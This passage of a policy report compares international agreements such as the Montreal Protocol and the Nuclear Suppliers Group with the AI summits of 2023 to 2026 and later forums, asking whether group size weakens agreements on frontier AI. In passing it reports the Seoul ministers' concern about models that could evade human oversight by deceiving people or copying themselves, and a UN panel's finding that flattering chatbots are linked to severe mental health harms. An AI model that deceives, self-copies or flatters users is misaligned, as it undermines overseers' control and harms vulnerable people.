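The history of methyl bromide, a pesticide that the protocol also restricts, suggests how much this matters. According to *LAWS666*, replacements were more expensive, and major agricultural exporters felt little pressure to develop them. Some countries that had made progress complained that competitors could seek exemptions and keep using methyl bromide. Although the treaty was the same, the incentives were closer to those in an AI race.

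Cheating on CFCs is also unusually easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than it should have, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the air, although a large data centre is hard to hide.

#### The UN climate talks

The first climate treaty, signed in 1992, mainly required countries to report and review what they were doing. The Kyoto Protocol then set numerical targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own targets, and the United States has left twice without a penalty.

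Like fossil fuels, AI is useful throughout the economy, and poorer countries resent limits that could hold back their development. But greenhouse gases come from billions of vehicles, farms, homes and factories, so a government that wants to cut emissions has to change the behaviour of most of its population. About a dozen companies develop frontier AI, and a government would have to control only a few of them to limit training runs. The climate talks are therefore a better guide to a treaty on how people everywhere use AI than to one on how companies train it.

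In other ways, AI may be harder to coordinate on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that it changes faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition. The claim about varied actors is doubtful when applied to training, but the claim about competition is strong. A country that cuts emissions on its own may lose some industry, while one that stops developing frontier AI on its own could fall behind its main military rival.

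#### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The founders were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The group now has 48 members, which agree on export guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own laws. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities but does not impose export controls. An equivalent agency for AI would likewise depend on governments to withhold chips.

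In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile. Belfield proposes letting countries import large numbers of advanced chips only if they comply with international safety standards.

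In 2024, Belfield thought chip smuggling was relatively insignificant. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, which makes that view hard to maintain. Trained models are even harder to control because people can copy them.

A government can also do some of this alone. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes how the United States later required a licence before any foreigner could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. International access to the more widely used model resumed on 1 July 2026, with tighter safeguards.

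The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a poor model for limits on AI development because its members restrict what other countries can buy without limiting what they build themselves. A similar group for AI might help keep frontier AI from spreading to more countries, but it would do nothing about a race between those that already have it.

The group was also small, and it included both the United States and the Soviet Union, which disagreed about a great deal but did not want more countries to have nuclear weapons. By contrast, the countries that control exports of AI chips exclude China, and one purpose of their controls is to slow its AI development.

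In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports the objection that supplier clubs can entrench inequality between countries. In one of these works, Boudreaux and others note that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear technology in the 1940s because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. American and Chinese leaders do not yet have a comparable shared view of AI.

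### Speed and private developers

Nuclear verification developed slowly. The IAEA began work in 1957, but its model agreement on inspections dates only from the early 1970s, as Belfield notes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the system still has significant gaps after decades of work. Several generations of frontier models can appear in the time it takes to negotiate a single treaty.

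Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests requiring members to give four months' notice before leaving, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. A longer notice period could let an outsider catch up. Four months is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study.

A limit on AI would also need some way to end. CFCs could disappear for good once there were substitutes, but most people who propose limiting AI eventually want its benefits. Finke looked at eight earlier agreements or groups of agreements, including the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and found that none specified the conditions under which it would end altogether. Finke recommends a fixed period of restriction, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue.

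Inspections are also harder to agree on when private companies are involved. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI developers have the same reason to object, because an inspector checking that a training run was within the limit might also learn how the company had made it efficient. By contrast, the weapons that American and Russian inspectors examined under the START treaties belonged to governments. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes how START I allowed both routine visits and short-notice inspections of suspicious activity.

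### Why small agreements may only look more successful

Governments don't choose the number of parties to an agreement at random. If they tend to handle easy problems in small groups, small groups will succeed more often even if group size has no effect on the outcome.

Suppose 80% of agreements on easy problems succeed and 20% of those on hard problems do, regardless of how many members they have. Also suppose there are 50 agreements of each kind, and governments use small groups for most of the easy problems.

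| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups | 32 of 40 succeed | 2 of 10 succeed | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Large groups | 8 of 10 succeed | 8 of 40 succeed | 16 of 50 (32%) |

If governments used small groups mostly for easy problems, small groups could appear more than twice as successful even if size had no effect. If governments instead used small groups for most of the hard problems, large groups would appear more successful. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal's conjecture that states restrict membership when cheating is tempting supports the second pattern. The bias in the review by Hoffman and colleagues could therefore go in either direction, and a real advantage of small groups could be larger than it appears.

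Evidence on failed negotiations is also limited, because researchers who study treaties mostly see the ones that states concluded. Some very small negotiations fail too. START II had only two parties, but their disagreements kept it from entering into force.

In all three cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the number of participants from the difficulty of the problem. The ozone talks could begin with a small group because a few countries made most of the CFCs, which also made the problem easier to solve. The climate talks included nearly every country because nearly every country emits greenhouse gases, and limiting the talks to fewer countries would not have reduced the number of power stations.

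HFCs, the coolants that replaced many CFCs, allow a better comparison because countries have tried to limit them under two treaties. They do little harm to the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol covered them along with other greenhouse gases, but set targets only for rich countries. In 2016, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs on a fixed schedule in both rich and poor countries. By then nearly every country belonged to both the Montreal Protocol and the UN climate talks, so the number of members cannot explain the difference. The Montreal Protocol's narrower subject, the small number of producers and the existing fund are more likely reasons. Companies had also had 19 years since Kyoto to develop alternatives to HFCs, which may have helped.

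## The record of the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Each of the four AI summits ended in one or more political declarations. A government can endorse these without asking its parliament and faces no penalty for ignoring them. None of the summits has tried to create legal obligations like those of the Montreal Protocol. The declarations still record what governments were willing to sign as the number of participants and subjects grew.

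The table below is based mainly on the official texts: the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the three Seoul documents in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Paris statement as released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi declaration on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

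Attendance is harder to compare. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford memo, describes the same group of governments at Bletchley and Seoul. The Paris statement mentions participants from over 100 countries. For New Delhi, NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration Signed by US, Russia, China* (2026) reports more than 500,000 visitors, a figure that doesn't show how many governments negotiated.

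| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Britain | South Korea and Britain | France, with India as co-chair | India |
| US president | Biden | Biden | Trump | Trump |
| Attendance | 28 countries and the EU | Roughly the Bletchley group | People from over 100 countries | More than 500,000 visitors |
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries and two organisations, later over 60 countries | 86 countries and two organisations, later 90 and two |
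| Themes | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| United States signed | Yes | Yes, both texts | No | Yes |
| China signed | Yes | No, neither text | Yes | Yes |
| New obligations | None binding; support for shared research on frontier safety | None binding; plans to define severe risks and link safety institutes | None binding; a platform for public-interest AI, observatories on jobs and energy | None binding; voluntary platforms and guidelines |
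| Deadlines | Meet again in 2024 | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Follow-up | Seoul summit, scientific report | Network of safety institutes, but no thresholds in the Paris statement | New Delhi summit | Geneva summit planned for June 2027 |

Published counts of signatories differ, mostly because countries kept joining. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. The Canadian copy of the Paris statement lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* lists 61 countries and the same two organisations, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64 signatories in total.

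The 88 endorsements of the New Delhi declaration in early reports came from 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU. The Indian ministry now lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

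Late joiners signed texts they could no longer change, so there were more signatories than governments that bargained over the wording. According to theory, it is the bargaining that gets harder as groups grow.

### China signs at Bletchley but not in Seoul

Signing the Bletchley Declaration gave China a place in the discussion of frontier AI without committing it to any particular rule. The declaration's agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and have each country develop its own policies to deal with them. The signatories accepted that their approaches might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also welcomed help for developing countries, a cause that China promotes. At the opening session, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, said that all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right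 to develop and use AI.

China attended the 2023 summit but was not in the smaller group that met on the second day to discuss testing frontier models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), that group consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 came from the same ten countries and the EU, whose leaders met by video. China had never belonged to this leaders' group, so its absence from the declaration was not a withdrawal.

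China would also have had reasons to dislike the leaders' text. One of its aims was to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase absent from the Bletchley Declaration. The leaders also supported the G7's code of conduct and welcomed principles from the OECD, and China belongs to neither organisation.

The ministers' statement, issued the next day, is harder to explain. Velasco and colleagues report that the whole Bletchley group took part in the ministers' session, which would include China. The statement does not mention democratic values, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed it. But it is much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers named two kinds of severe risk: models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves. They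 said governments had a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of dangerous models. They also planned to identify thresholds above which the risk would be severe unless developers took precautions.

The text does not explain China's absence. China may have feared that other governments would use such thresholds against its companies, or it may have preferred to deal with these subjects at the UN. But its absence alone is weak evidence of an objection. Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley and are missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand, which had not signed at Bletchley, are on it. It would be odd to read Ireland's absence as a protest, especially as the EU signed.

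### The refusals in Paris

France had moved the Paris summit away from safety before the American delegation arrived. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, by a member of the steering committee, lists five themes: public interest, the future of work, trust and security, global governance, and innovation. According to DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), the organisers removed panels on AI safety from the official programme at the last minute. They also moved a discussion of the main scientific report on AI risk to a side event.

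In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the philosopher Rob Reich describes a shift from risk and safety to opportunity and national self-interest. Reich attributes this partly to France's wish to prove that Europe could do more than regulate American companies. In that respect, the shift came from the host wanting a different kind of summit rather than from many parties gradually watering down a text.

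On the second day, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI rather than its safety, and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by handwringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also wanted American AI to remain the standard other countries use, and cautioned them against working with authoritarian governments.

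The speech set out a general policy and did not discuss the clauses of the Paris statement, so it explains the American refusal only indirectly. "Handwringing about safety" is very unlikely to have been the main problem with the statement, which gives safety one short paragraph. Ali Knott, an academic from New Zealand, complains in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the statement contains nothing concrete about risk and does not mention the International AI Safety Report.

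Other parts of the statement fit Vance's complaints better. The signatories wanted to avoid market concentration, coordinate AI governance internationally and support a new UN dialogue. They called for a "global reflection" on subjects including sustainable development, gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property. An analysis carried by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, describes the summit as very critical of AI monopolies and contrasts this with Vance's call for as few obstacles as possible for technology companies.

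Britain gave different reasons. A spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked enough practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address the harder questions AI raises for national security. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so it evidently did not object to the wider agenda. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests its concern about security was sincere.

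The drafting history also gives some support to the complaint about governance. A version dated 7 February, circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), contained a sentence about working towards a map of existing areas of AI governance. In the final version this passage was even vaguer, and the signatories merely took note of discussions in other forums. Neither Britain nor the United States signed it.

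The United States and Britain refused the text for conflicting reasons. Vance wanted fewer rules, while Britain wanted more clarity about governance and more attention to security. Adding what Britain asked for could have made the text even less acceptable to the United States. A smaller meeting would have had the same difficulty, since both countries would have attended.

### What both powers could accept in New Delhi

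A year later, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which had more themes and more signatories than the Paris statement. Its wording largely explains why all three endorsed it. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and in six places the signatories only "take note" of an initiative, such as a charter on wider access to AI, a collection of successful uses or a network of scientific institutions. Countries could endorse the declaration without joining any of these initiatives.

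The New Delhi declaration also omits much of what might have bothered the United States in Paris, including any mention of market concentration, gender equality, intellectual property or the UN. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. The declaration creates no body with any authority and twice promises to respect national sovereignty or national laws.

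Most of what remained appealed to everyone. Poorer countries want cheaper access to AI, and China has long called for this on their behalf. The declaration supports access without requiring anyone to provide it, so the United States could sign and still keep its controls on chip exports. Wider adoption also means more customers for American and Chinese companies.

The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration. Its section on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a collection of shared tools and tests. According to Creati.ai's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the United States had declined earlier that month to back the latest International AI Safety Report, while China and the EU supported it. If this is correct, the American government was willing to endorse a text on the benefits of AI but not a scientific assessment of its dangers.

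Britain's signature on the New Delhi declaration is the most surprising. The declaration has even less on global governance than the Paris statement, and only general language on security. The reasons Britain gave for not signing in Paris should have led it to refuse again. It may have lowered its standards or cared more about relations with India. It may also have been reluctant in Paris to sign a text the United States had rejected.

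The voluntary wording was already in a draft dated 10 February, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which is almost identical to the final text, so it was not a last-minute concession. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day later than expected, but the delay changed very little in the text. However, the draft was already a revision, so governments may have removed stronger language earlier.

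### Whether numbers and breadth weakened the texts

The table seems to support the view that large groups and wide agendas weaken agreements. As the number of themes rose from two to seven and the number of endorsing countries roughly tripled, the texts became less specific about frontier AI. The word "frontier" appears eight times in the Bletchley Declaration and twelve times in the Seoul ministers' statement, but never in the Paris or New Delhi texts. Word counts are a crude measure, but a closer reading gives the same result. The Seoul ministers described particular dangerous capabilities, while the only risks the Paris signatories promised to address were those to "information integrity", meaning false or misleading content.

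Ministers at Seoul went further than the Bletchley Declaration, but after that summit governments became less precise about the problem and what they planned to do about it. There were no legal obligations to weaken.

The two Seoul texts can also be compared, since they share a host, a date and an American administration. The ministers' statement had 28 parties and the leaders' declaration had 11, yet the ministers were more specific about severe risks and only they set a deadline for thresholds. If the number of parties were decisive, the leaders' text should have been the more specific one. The comparison isn't a clean test, because leaders usually sign general statements and leave details to ministers, and the leaders also adopted an annex on cooperation between safety institutes. But the ministers' statement shows that 27 countries and the EU could agree on fairly specific language about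 frontier AI when the hosts asked for it and China did not sign.

The comparison between the earlier and later summits is much less informative, because too many things changed together. Suppose that only the number of endorsers mattered, and that texts become vague somewhere above 30. Bletchley and Seoul would then produce specific texts, and Paris and New Delhi vague ones. The same division would appear if the only factor were the number of themes (two or three at the earlier summits, six or seven at the later ones), the American president, or whether Britain was hosting. Any other change between May 2024 and February 2025 would fit the four summits equally well.

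The series has not held a summit with 90 countries and one narrow subject, or a small summit on frontier safety with the Trump administration taking part. Either would help to separate the effects of the number of countries, the breadth of the agenda and the change of US administration.

Governments at the summits cannot veto clauses, although the earlier arithmetic assumed that any party could. France published its statement without the United States or Britain, and India published a list of endorsers that kept growing. A government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it but cannot stop others from endorsing it. The host only has to weaken the text if it wants a particular government's signature, so the American position matters more than the number of small countries attending.

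A broad agenda may have been a cause of high participation as well as a result of it. A country without frontier developers has more to say about jobs, energy and access to computing power than about the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. France and India put those subjects on the agenda, and more countries signed. This would have been successful issue linkage if the new subjects had persuaded anyone to accept limits on frontier AI, but in Paris and New Delhi they largely replaced the frontier agenda.

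The New Delhi summit fits the prediction that large talks with a wide agenda are more likely to end in a weak text than in no text. It also shows why the signatures of both great powers are a poor measure of success. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, neither of which required them to change anything. China did not endorse the most specific text, and the United States did not endorse the text that covered market power most fully.

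The Seoul thresholds are the clearest sign of a stall. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, nine months later. The Paris statement notes the "voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits, but neither it nor the New Delhi declaration mentions thresholds. The ministers had only expressed an "ambition", so nobody had broken a promise, and no organisation was responsible for following up.

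### Results that lasted

The summits' most durable product is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. At Bletchley, governments supported a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to a British government account published by the UK Parliament. An interim version was ready for Seoul. The first full report followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Wiggin, *International AI Safety Report published*, 2026).

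The report survived the change of agenda in Paris and the reported loss of American support because scientists can publish a review without every government's consent, and readers in a country that does not endorse it can still use it.

The summits also encouraged governments to build technical expertise. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States created one too. In Seoul, the leaders agreed to link such institutes in an international network, which by early 2025 included nine countries and the EU, but not China. The institutes give governments people who can test models, which would be useful under any future agreement. Without China, however, the network cannot set a common standard for all frontier AI.

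Companies also made commitments in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A Chinese developer joined them, although the Chinese government signed neither official text. Velasco and colleagues credit the regular meetings with pressuring companies and strengthening the position of their safety teams. This is plausible, but the claim comes partly from people involved in the summits, and some companies might have published safety policies anyway.

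AI100, a Stanford-based project that convenes a panel of experts every five years to study the effects of AI, released a report in November 2026. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes the 127-page report, written by a panel chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. According to Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (2026), the panel concluded that AI governance is fragmented, that states increasingly treat it as a matter of national security, and that there is little agreement on its direction. *L’intelligenza artificiale corre più veloce dei governi*, on the Italian blog beppegrillo.it, summarises the panel's verdict on the summits as limited progress towards legally binding commitments.

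The official texts support this assessment. They contain no legally binding commitments, so "limited" may even be too generous. But the assessment is a little harsh on the series as a whole, because the hosts never set out to write a treaty, and counting only legal commitments leaves out the scientific report and the institutes. The panel's remark about national security suggests that conflicting goals are a cause of the trouble, but it is an expert opinion about the general trend and doesn't test that explanation against others.

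### The Oxford plan for a core group

Velasco and colleagues published their memo in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. They drew on a workshop with representatives of earlier summits' organisers, and the 30 authors include Bengio, several Chinese scholars and employees of Google DeepMind. Not all of them agree with every recommendation. They worried most that the series might lose its focus on advanced AI, which was not the main subject of any other forum.

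They considered three possible scopes:

- Only the governance of advanced AI, as at Bletchley. This allows concentrated work on the main risks but may seem too negative to countries that want the benefits.
- Advanced AI and its opportunities, as in Seoul. This could attract more countries while keeping attention on the most capable systems.
- Advanced AI and other topics, as in Paris. This includes subjects such as misinformation and the future of work, and could draw the summits into wider disputes about technology companies.

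The memo recommends splitting the summit into two tracks. A core group would discuss the risks and governance of advanced AI, with leading companies participating, possibly as observers. A wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The core group would set its own agenda, and the host would set the wider group's. Velasco and colleagues would concentrate any political declarations on the core track, so that a dispute about jobs or culture would not hold up an agreement on dangerous models.

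They suggest 16 possible core members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. This is the leaders' group from Bletchley and Seoul plus five additions, of which China is by far the most important. Members would qualify on criteria such as AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, expertise or regulations, which the group would review periodically.

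The plan also includes more continuity between summits. A small permanent team would keep records and track commitments, and past, present and future hosts would plan the agenda together. Officials and technical experts would meet between the annual summits. When the proposals on thresholds disappeared from view after Seoul, a permanent team could at least have asked each government for its proposal and published the answers.

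The main objection is that a select group lacks legitimacy. People in excluded countries could fairly ask why a few rich states should decide how to manage risks that affect everyone. The proposed core has no member from Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all attended the Bletchley summit. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose to address it through the wider track, regular contact with the UN and a way for other countries to join the core later. They also warn that a group with open membership could struggle to decide anything.

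The strength of the objection depends on what the core group decides. If its members only restrict their own developers, other countries gain some safety and give up little. If the members also restrict who can buy advanced chips or download powerful models, they burden countries that had no vote. Countries outside the nuclear supplier clubs resented those clubs for the same reason.

A limit on training runs may also work better with fewer than sixteen members, and incident reporting with more. The membership includes several countries with neither frontier developers nor a major role in the supply chain, but not Taiwan, the main producer of AI chips.

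Separate tracks also make it harder to trade incident reporting for access to computing power, as in the earlier example of issue linkage, because one group discusses risks and another discusses benefits. The host or the permanent team would have to bring the two sets of negotiations back together. The memo does not discuss this problem at length.

The plan would not have settled the argument in Paris either. A core track on security might have satisfied Britain, but the American delegation had come to complain about the emphasis on safety. Velasco and colleagues themselves write that sustained political will matters more than any particular institutional design.

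In a July 2026 update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) renewed the case for two tracks, with technical meetings alongside the summits so that growing public engagement does not displace work on frontier AI. By then the series had announced hosts through 2028, which addressed the earlier uncertainty about whether it would continue, but it still relied on a temporary secretariat and agendas chosen by the host.

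### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. On 12 August 2026, the government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The theme could include frontier risk, but it would equally suit another declaration about the benefits of AI.

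SATW's *Genf als Bühne* reports that the Swiss government hopes to mediate fairly between the great powers and contribute to workable global rules. The government also wants to present its own sector-by-sector approach to AI regulation. Switzerland has no frontier developer to protect and belongs to neither rival bloc, which may make it easier for American and Chinese officials to attend. Velasco and colleagues recommended neutral venues for this reason.

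The memo's plan would nevertheless have ruled Geneva out, because only members of the core group could bid to host and Switzerland is not among the 16 countries and organisations on the memo's list. The same rule would exclude every country in Africa and Latin America, although the memo also recommends rotating the summit between regions.

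## What larger and smaller forums have achieved

Between 10 and 90 countries signed the texts from the AI summits. Other forums that met in 2026 ranged in size from two governments to all 193 members of the United Nations. This range allows a rough test of whether the number of parties is the main obstacle. If it is, the smallest forums should have agreed on the most demanding obligations.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is a briefing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, that describes most of these forums. It also summarises a closed discussion that Brookings helped organise in July, where participants gave their opinions of the results.

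| Forum | Members | Main subjects | Obligations on frontier AI | Results by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 countries | Access, development, safety, human rights | None | One session and a scientific report |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | Access and development | No clear commitments | A founding agreement |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, ten of the San Francisco Declaration | Supply chains for AI | None | Plans for working groups and a shipping pilot |
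| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU in early 2025 | Methods for testing models | None | Joint trial tests |
| G7 summit at Évian | Seven countries and the EU | Child safety, supply chains, infrastructure | None | Nine declarations |
| US–China talks | Two countries | Incidents, misuse, military use | A promise to set up an incident channel | A first session, but no working channel by mid-November |

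### The UN dialogue and its scientific panel

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva for two days in July. Its four themes were the opportunities and effects of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Six months of consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Only governments put capacity-building first, which means helping countries that lack the skills, computing power and institutions to use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first.

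If most governments care more about access than about frontier risk, shrinking the forum would not necessarily change its agenda. Ten governments drawn at random from the 193 UN member states would probably have much the same priorities as the full group, so which governments take part matters more than how many.

The dialogue produced no obligations. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. Some participants in the Brookings discussion thought the Geneva dialogue had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

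The scientific panel has a three-year mandate and has delivered its first report. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. According to the panel, the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The panel also documents links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health harms. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. This makes the report less useful to ministers deciding what to do, but governments have less to disagree about.

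The largest forum did reasonably well at sharing scientific findings. But participants in the Brookings discussion complained that outsiders can see little of how frontier developers reduce risks, beyond what the companies choose to publish.

In the same week, the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, held the first meeting of its AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state from countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore, as well as executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission is much smaller than the UN dialogue and includes companies as members, yet it chose to prioritize the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

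### China's new organisation

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships at the conference with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, which would match the 29 signatories if they include China.

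China's planning agency also published an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. A Chinese research academy had used the UN meetings in Geneva to invite organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. This could be useful for setting standards for testing, since the network of safety institutes has no Chinese member.

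Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the new organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also thought China had helped poorer countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. American and European think tanks convened the discussion, so its participants may have judged a Chinese project harshly, and an organisation with a headquarters and staff could outlast a summit declaration. But apart from China, the organisation's members have few or no frontier developers to restrain. They want access to AI and China wants to provide it, so there was little to bargain over.

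Chinese officials present their approach as open to everyone. After the September summit with the United States, a foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November, after reporters asked about Pax Silica, an American initiative, another spokesman objected to what VOA (2026) paraphrases as "closed, exclusive groupings".

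### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel to secure supplies of the chips, minerals and other goods that AI depends on. By the end of June 2026, 24 parties had signed its founding declaration, counting the EU as one, and Taiwan had endorsed the principles separately. A looser statement on the opportunities of AI attracted 35 signatories that month, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

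On 15 November, ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mostly defines what the signatories want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software and knowledge that would give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage if they stole or acquired them. "Critical infrastructure" covers the ports, power supplies, networks and digital platforms behind AI supply chains. The signatories call protecting these things "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups,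 but they do not commit to any specific action by a specific date.

The State Department proposed five groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure hubs, and the security of AI systems. Delegates discussed what the groups might deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The most concrete project dates from July, before the groups were proposed, when the State Department invited bids for three grants of $1 million to $50 million to build a system for tracking and speeding up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports.

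Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists common criticisms of the initiative, including that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Even so, the initiative went from six founders to a shared set of definitions in under a year. Part of the reason is that members can keep the benefits for themselves. Countries outside the group do not automatically get a safer supply of chips, so there is less free riding than in efforts to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which benefit every country. Much of the burden also falls on outsiders, because the signatories want to stop hostile actors from obtaining technology but none has agreed to test its own models more thoroughly or release them later.

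The security working group could eventually change this if, for example, its members agreed on how developers should protect their models from theft. That would reduce misuse without requiring anyone to give up a lead.

### The safety institutes and the G7

The network of government AI safety institutes is about as large as the group that signed in San Francisco, and six governments belong to both: the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The institutes work on how to measure what a model can do, which is a narrower and more technical subject. In joint trials, several institutes have tested the same model and compared their results. This helps to build a testing standard, but the network cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay the release of one that does badly.

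Each institute has to negotiate its own access. The American one, now part of the standards agency NIST, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Its annual budget is only $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, as the researchers Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin point out in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The United States spends less even though it has the most frontier developers and Britain has hardly any.

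The G7 is smaller still, and its members are rich and allied. When its leaders met in Évian, France, in June 2026, they invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French company Mistral to a working lunch. Apart from China's absence, few settings would be better suited to an agreement on frontier AI.

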